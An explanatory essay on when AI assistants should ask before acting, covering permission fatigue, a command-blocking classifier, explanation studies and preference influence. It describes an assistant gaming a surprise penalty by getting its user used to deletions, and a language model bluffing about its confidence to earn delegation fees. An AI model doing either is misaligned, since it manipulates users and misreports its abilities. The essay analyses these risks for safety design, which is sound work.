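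Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through a programming session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those shown after 50 or more requests.

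The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had none of their own files to lose and may have been less careful than usual. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been people who clicked through quickly from the start. Anthropic published the results to support a change to its own product. Even so, the command was clearly dangerous, and a user is even less likely to stop at a subtler request, such as one to move some photos.

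This changes the rule for asking. If the user notices an unwanted action only with probability $r$, a question is worth asking when

$$p \times L \times r > c$$

With a 0.05 chance of an objection and a loss of 60 minutes, asking an attentive user prevents an expected loss of 3 minutes. If the user notices unwanted actions at the testers' average rate, asking prevents a loss of 0.4 minutes, less than the minute it takes to ask. At the testers' rate after 50 requests, it prevents a loss of 0.15 minutes. Asking saves more time than it takes only if the user notices more than a third of unwanted actions.

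The assistant should use a safe alternative if one is nearly as good, because going ahead without asking would still expose the user to an expected loss of 3 minutes. Each question may also make the user less attentive to later ones, so a trivial question does more harm than taking up a minute. An assistant should save its questions for actions that would do serious damage. In Anthropic's earlier study, only 0.8 per cent of the actions that agents took through its programming interface appeared to be irreversible, so an agent that asked only about those would ask roughly 8 questions per 1,000 actions.

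Under Anthropic's new default, a second program, called a classifier, checks Claude's actions and blocks commands that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. Claude then usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. In one real case that Anthropic describes, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and the classifier stopped Claude from using a role with full administrative control.

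A check of this kind is closer to the views based on harm and authorisation than to the view based on avoiding surprise. It can let through a harmless action the user would never have predicted and stop a destructive one the user expected. It also doesn't help much with matters of taste, because a classifier that detects destructive actions isn't designed to block a tidy but unwanted reorganisation of someone's photo albums.

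### Explaining instead of asking

An assistant can also tell the user what it is about to do, and why, without waiting for an answer. Gervasio, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *Explanation to Avert Surprise*, propose this for teams of people and robots. They got the idea from watching software agents suddenly change course, when they would assume that something had gone wrong and then discover that the agent had a good reason.

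Instead of modelling what a particular person expects, they list seven situations in which almost anyone would be surprised:

- The agent departs from what it did in similar situations before.
- It responds to an unusual situation.
- It relies on information the person doesn't have.
- It goes against a stated preference.
- It chooses a less obvious option that works equally well.
- It changes its plan.
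- It takes an indirect route.

This avoids much of the difficulty of inferring how likely a user thinks an action is. An assistant that has always cleared the caches first can tell from its own records that starting with the music library would be a change. The list also covers actions the user expects but doesn't want. A user who has complained three times about the assistant emptying the trash probably expects it to happen a fourth time, but the assistant would still have to say something because emptying it would go against a stated preference.

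Gervasio and colleagues tried such explanations on four people following a simulated team of firefighting drones. All four found them useful, but a study that small shows little more than that the idea is worth testing. The researchers also point out that a warning gives people a chance to change the plan. If a drone announces that it is leaving for a fast-growing fire, the person in charge can send a different one. An early explanation can therefore work as a check-in if the person has time to respond and the agent obeys.

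Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, measured how surprise relates to wanting an explanation. They gave 33 people descriptions of a kitchen robot doing something unexpected. In one, the user asks the robot to put the used cups in the dishwasher, and it goes to the dishwasher first, leaving the cups on the table. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3, which would raise an even chance to about 77 per cent.

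Participants also rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation from 1 to 5. Explaining the circumstances behind the action scored 4.38. In the dishwasher example, the robot would explain that the door is closed and that it can't open the door with its hands full. Naming only the action scored 1.53, and naming only the overall goal scored 1.59. Announcing an action without explaining the circumstances may remove the surprise, but people apparently find it almost useless.

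Wang and colleagues then wrote a rule for deciding when the robot should explain itself. For every action, the robot keeps a list of the actions the user would expect next. Going through a door, for example, is on the list for opening it. If the robot's next action isn't on the list, the robot explains it and then adds it to the list, so it won't explain the same pair of actions again. Each user can have a separate set of lists. The rule runs in a simulated household, but the researchers haven't yet tested it with people.

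On the laptop, the user might expect the assistant to follow "list large files" with "show the list". If the assistant prepares to delete the old project folders instead, the rule requires it to explain itself. But the deletion is then added to the list of expected actions, even if the explanation alarmed the user, and next time the assistant would delete folders without explaining. A safer rule would add an action only if the user accepted it, and would never treat an irreversible action as expected just because it had happened before.

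Explanations also take up the user's attention. Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012), in *Are explanations always important?*, had 14 people keep a two-week diary of their use of everyday intelligent software, where mistakes have minor consequences. The participants wanted an explanation in only 7 per cent of entries. For such software, a short note that the user can ignore is usually enough. When the user can't undo an action, the assistant should explain it and then wait for an answer, because a user who says nothing may not have read the explanation.

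## Who shapes the user's expectations?

An explanation changes what the user expects, and so does everything else the user sees an assistant do. An assistant can therefore avoid surprising its user either by keeping to what the user already expects or by getting the user to expect something else, and the threshold rule allows both.

### Two ways to lower surprise

Suppose a developer trains the laptop assistant by giving it one point for each gigabyte it frees and taking away five points for each bit of surprisal. Clearing the caches frees 3 gigabytes at about 0.5 bits, which scores about 0.4. Deleting the old project folders frees 30 gigabytes at about 6.6 bits, which scores about −3.2, so the assistant clears the caches. But if the user's credence that the assistant would delete the folders rose from 0.01 to 0.017, deleting them would score higher than clearing the caches.

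The assistant could raise that credence by mentioning in its weekly summaries that people often delete old project folders, or simply by deleting some. Suppose that after one deletion the user's credence in another is 0.25, which is 2 bits of surprise. A second deletion of the same size then scores 20. Over the two tasks, deleting folders both times scores 16.8 points, while clearing the caches both times scores 0.9. Training favours whatever scores higher, so the penalty that the developer added to prevent a deletion would encourage the assistant to delete folders in both tasks.

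A fixed threshold creates a similar incentive if the developer rewards the assistant for freeing space. Once the user's credence reached 0.10, the assistant could delete the folders without asking.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a similar claim about social media in his book *Human Compatible*. The algorithms that choose what people see there typically aim to maximise clicks. According to Rohin Shah's summary of the book, Russell argues that they end up making users' preferences more predictable, which in practice pushes people towards more extreme political views. The New Statesman quotes Russell as saying that these algorithms learned to modify "the user's mind". For example, if a moderate reader clicks on half of all political articles and a committed reader clicks on nine in ten from their own side, turning the moderate reader into a committed one gains 0.4 clicks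 per article.

Russell's algorithms make the user more predictable to the system, whereas the assistant would make its own behaviour more predictable to the user. But in both cases the system's score depends partly on a person's state of mind, which the system can change.

The evidence that recommendation algorithms have done this is mixed. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018) found, in a mathematical model, that recommendations chosen to maximise clicks favour more extreme opinions, and that the effect depends on how well the algorithm attracts clicks. But *Recommendations and User Agency* (2019) cites empirical work in which personalisation had only a limited effect on political polarisation and could make people's reading more varied. Both papers are several years old, and neither is about assistants.

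### Systems that influence what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) formalizes this problem. It starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent chooses actions, moves between states and collects a reward at each step. In the paper's version, the person's *cognitive state* $\theta$ can also change, including through the agent's actions, so the same event may be worth different amounts to the person at different times.

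In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He doesn't want to see them, but if he saw them he would become a conspiracy theorist and want more. Suppose the system maximises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and each step counts for whatever it is worth to Bob at that moment. The first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores +100, so converting Bob pays off from the third step. The laptop assistant that deletes folders to get its user used to deletions is in the same position.

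Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person can change once and never change back. If the best average reward after the change is higher than the best without it, a system that plans far enough ahead always has an incentive to cause the change.

If the system instead judged everything by what the person wanted at the start, and Bob was already a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one and convert him back if he changed his mind. Another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man who longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. The system would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

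Making the system plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives but strengthens others. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses users' trust only later, so a short-sighted system has more reason to use it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks encouraging undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious one allows only behaviour that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, the system can then only do nothing. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on this work, argues that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so developers should try to govern it.

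### From preferences to expectations

A cognitive state includes beliefs as well as preferences. Carroll and colleagues think a change in someone's beliefs about the world generally shouldn't count as a change in what they want. They suggest a system could judge events as the person would if they had accurate beliefs, so that it would gain nothing by deceiving them.

This works for a belief such as "I have a backup of those folders", which is true or false whatever the assistant says. It doesn't work for the user's expectations about the assistant, because the assistant can make those come true. If the assistant persuades the user that it will probably delete the folders, and then deletes them, the user's belief was correct.

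A developer therefore has to decide which of the user's expectations count. Carroll and colleagues compare options that closely resemble the developer's, though they don't discuss the threshold rule.

| Credence that must reach the threshold | Result on the laptop |
|---|---|
| The user's credence just before the action | The assistant gains by getting the user used to deletions |
| The user's credence on the first day | The assistant still asks before moving photos after the user has agreed fifty times |
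| The credence the user would have if the assistant had never acted | The user has little to base a credence on |
| Every credence the user might come to have | The assistant has to ask about almost everything |

The third option matches how Carroll and colleagues define influence, as a departure from how the person would have changed if the system had done nothing. That baseline is reasonable for political opinions, which people form from many sources. It fits expectations of an assistant less well, because people form those largely by watching the assistant work.

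Users also learn what to expect from how developers present an assistant. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) suggests that people could see a system as more autonomous if it switches by itself between the roles of assistant and friend. The developer's design may therefore lead users to expect more initiative before the assistant has done anything for them.

Schiller and colleagues argue that by acting for someone, an assistant also helps to form the person whose expectations it consults. People's behaviour shapes their preferences as well as reflecting them, so someone whose assistant always picks the restaurant may come to like what it picks. An assistant optimised for accurate prediction might keep its user's preferences stable, making it harder for the user to realise that they want something different. Schiller and colleagues call the result the "essentialist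 self 2.0". They also consider the opposite possibility, that an assistant might exploit how changeable people are to keep them engaged.

Their own test is whether users can recognise themselves in the assistant's actions. If they are right, that test becomes easier to pass as users grow more like the assistant's picture of them. Their argument is philosophical, and they don't measure whether assistants have this effect. They also hold that other people and technologies always help to form who we are. On that view, no user's expectations were ever free of influence, so the objection has to be to particular kinds of influence.

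### Informing and manipulating

Some changes in users' expectations are plainly legitimate, such as those Gabriel and colleagues foresee as users learn what assistants can do. But this kind of learning is hard to distinguish from manipulation.

Christiano responds to a similar worry by arguing that an AI system should influence its users only in ways they want. If asked whether he wanted his AI to change his values without his knowledge, he would say no, however pleasant the conversation. He proposes asking the system what it is trying to achieve. If it admits that it is trying to get him to believe something, he can tell it to stop. If it lies, it has to keep its story consistent under further questions, which makes the failure much easier to detect.

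His critics reply that a system could pass this test and still mislead people. Suppose it openly offers to discuss a moral question and answers everything honestly, but gives too much weight to one kind of argument. It presents the arguments as clearly as it can, which also makes them very persuasive. The user finds nothing wrong and adopts a mistaken view. Since the system now follows the user's new wishes, nothing pushes the user back towards the old ones. Many users have only a vague idea of how they want to be influenced, so the system's own tendencies may determine how it influences them.

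Christiano accepts that the user's wishes change. He wants people to be no worse off than if they had reflected without the system, and doesn't expect any AI to rule out moral error. He also thinks changes in work, schooling and religion over the last few centuries may have altered people's values in unwanted ways more than AI will.

The critics mainly argue that no objective line separates informing from manipulating, so someone has to draw it by judgement. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) draws it at concealment, defining AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards a hidden objective. This definition covers weekly summaries written to make deletions seem normal, but not the honest system with a biased view of morality. Carroll and colleagues show that the influence in Bob's case may seem desirable if only the story changes and the mathematics stays the same, which supports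 the critics.

The question matters because AI systems change people's minds. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems in experiments are often at least as persuasive as non-experts. The report adds that training on user feedback could make them more persuasive, though much of their influence is harmless or beneficial.

Under the threshold rule, a developer could avoid many of the hard cases by counting a rise in the user's credence only if the user had a real chance to refuse what they now expect. The limit would then loosen after the user agreed to fifty photo moves, but not after the assistant deleted folders without asking. This condition wouldn't protect a user who agreed because an honest but biased assistant had persuaded them.

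### When an agent reports its own confidence

Users also form expectations about whether an assistant will succeed, often from what it tells them. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), a study of how detail and confidence in AI answers affect people's beliefs, recommends that a model's expressed confidence match its underlying certainty. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) examine whether an agent has any reason to express its confidence accurately when it earns a fee each time a user delegates to it.

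Suppose a finished task is worth 10 to the user, the effort of doing it themselves offsets 5 of that, and an agent charges a fee of 2, which it keeps even if it fails. Delegating is worthwhile only if the agent's chance of success is above 0.7. The agent knows whether its chance is 0.9 or 0.3, and reports either high or low confidence. An honest agent reports truthfully, while a strategic one reports whatever will earn it the most in fees. The user doesn't know which kind of agent this is or how capable it is, and can see how well it performs only by delegating.

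Arghal and colleagues prove that a strategic agent won't settle on honest reporting in a two-round version of the game. If the user believed every report, they would blame bad luck for any failure that followed a confident one. The agent would then bluff, because bluffing would carry no penalty. When the user delegates only after a confident report, an agent whose reputation can survive a failure bluffs on every hard task. An agent with a more fragile reputation bluffs every time if it cares enough about the immediate fee, and only some of the time otherwise. Agents may also understate their confidence, but only if the user thinks fewer than half of agents are honest.

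The researchers then gave a language model the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task, so that it couldn't misreport its chances through ignorance. It claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it would probably fail. It almost never understated its confidence on the easy tasks.

They also had the model answer multiple-choice mathematics questions and estimate its chances of being right. It was already overconfident outside the game, with average confidence of 0.822 and accuracy of 0.726. The game's incentives doubled the gap between confidence and accuracy. When the model reported confidence of at least 0.90, it was right 86.8 per cent of the time outside the game and 74.0 per cent inside it.

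Being sceptical doesn't solve the user's problem. In the example above, suppose half the tasks are easy and every agent bluffs on 56 per cent of the hard ones. A confident report is then followed by success only about 68 per cent of the time, so a user who knew this would never delegate, and would give up a gain of 2 on every easy task. Arghal and colleagues estimate that a user who trusted the model's reports would lose 68 per cent of what they could have gained from an honest agent. Even if the user knew exactly how the model reported, 71 per cent of that loss would remain.

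The user in these experiments was a mathematical rule, and real people may be more or less trusting. The game also rewarded the agent whether or not it succeeded, so the results don't show how often assistants in everyday use misreport. But the researchers point out that such an incentive can arise without anyone designing it, since training on human feedback can already make models deceptive or sycophantic.

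A penalty for surprise would discourage this kind of bluff. Suppose a task has a 0.3 chance of success and the user adopts whatever figure the agent gives. The user's average surprisal is 0.9 bits if the agent reports 0.3, and 2.4 bits if it claims 0.9. The penalty rewards accuracy here because the agent can't choose whether it succeeds. But the agent does choose whether to delete the folders, so the same penalty gives it a reason to make the user expect the deletion.

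### People other than the user

When several people share an assistant, the threshold rule needs a way to combine their credences. One option is to average them, but if three housemates each give a credence of 0.15 to the assistant moving some shared photos and a fourth gives 0.02, the average is about 0.12, so a threshold of 0.10 would let the assistant move them and surprise the fourth. Using the lowest credence would protect everyone, but in a large household there would nearly always be someone who didn't expect a given action, so the assistant would be asking almost constantly. Neither method takes account of whose photos they are.

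Sometimes the expectations conflict. One housemate may be 90 per cent sure that the assistant will delete old receipts at the end of the month, and another 90 per cent sure that it will keep them. Either way, it will do something that one of them thought at most 10 per cent likely, so they need to agree on a rule beforehand. One housemate can also shape another's expectations. If the first keeps approving deletions, the second will see them happen and come to expect them without having agreed to them. Carroll and colleagues note that choosing among one person's preferences at different times is similar to choosing among different people's preferences.

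People who don't use the assistant have even less protection. In an example from *Human Compatible* that Shah relates, Harriet is going to be late for a meeting with Ivan, so her assistant arranges for Ivan to be even later. Harriet may fully expect this and be delighted. The threshold rule would allow it because Ivan's expectations don't count, although Gabriel and colleagues leave room for society's interests.

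Considering Ivan's expectations wouldn't be enough, because after the third such meeting he would probably expect the delay and still have good reason to object. Russell doubts that laws could prevent all such behaviour, because a very capable assistant could find legal but antisocial things to do, such as jumping a queue. If developers instead built assistants to help whoever needed it most, the assistants would leave their owners to help people in much poorer countries, and nobody would buy one.

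Shah is more hopeful about a world in which everyone has a capable assistant. People already penalise each other for breaking social norms, and they might keep doing so with their assistants' help. He thinks the outcome depends on whether AI makes it easier to break norms or to detect and punish those who do. If Ivan's assistant could work out why he was late, Ivan could stop agreeing to meet Harriet.
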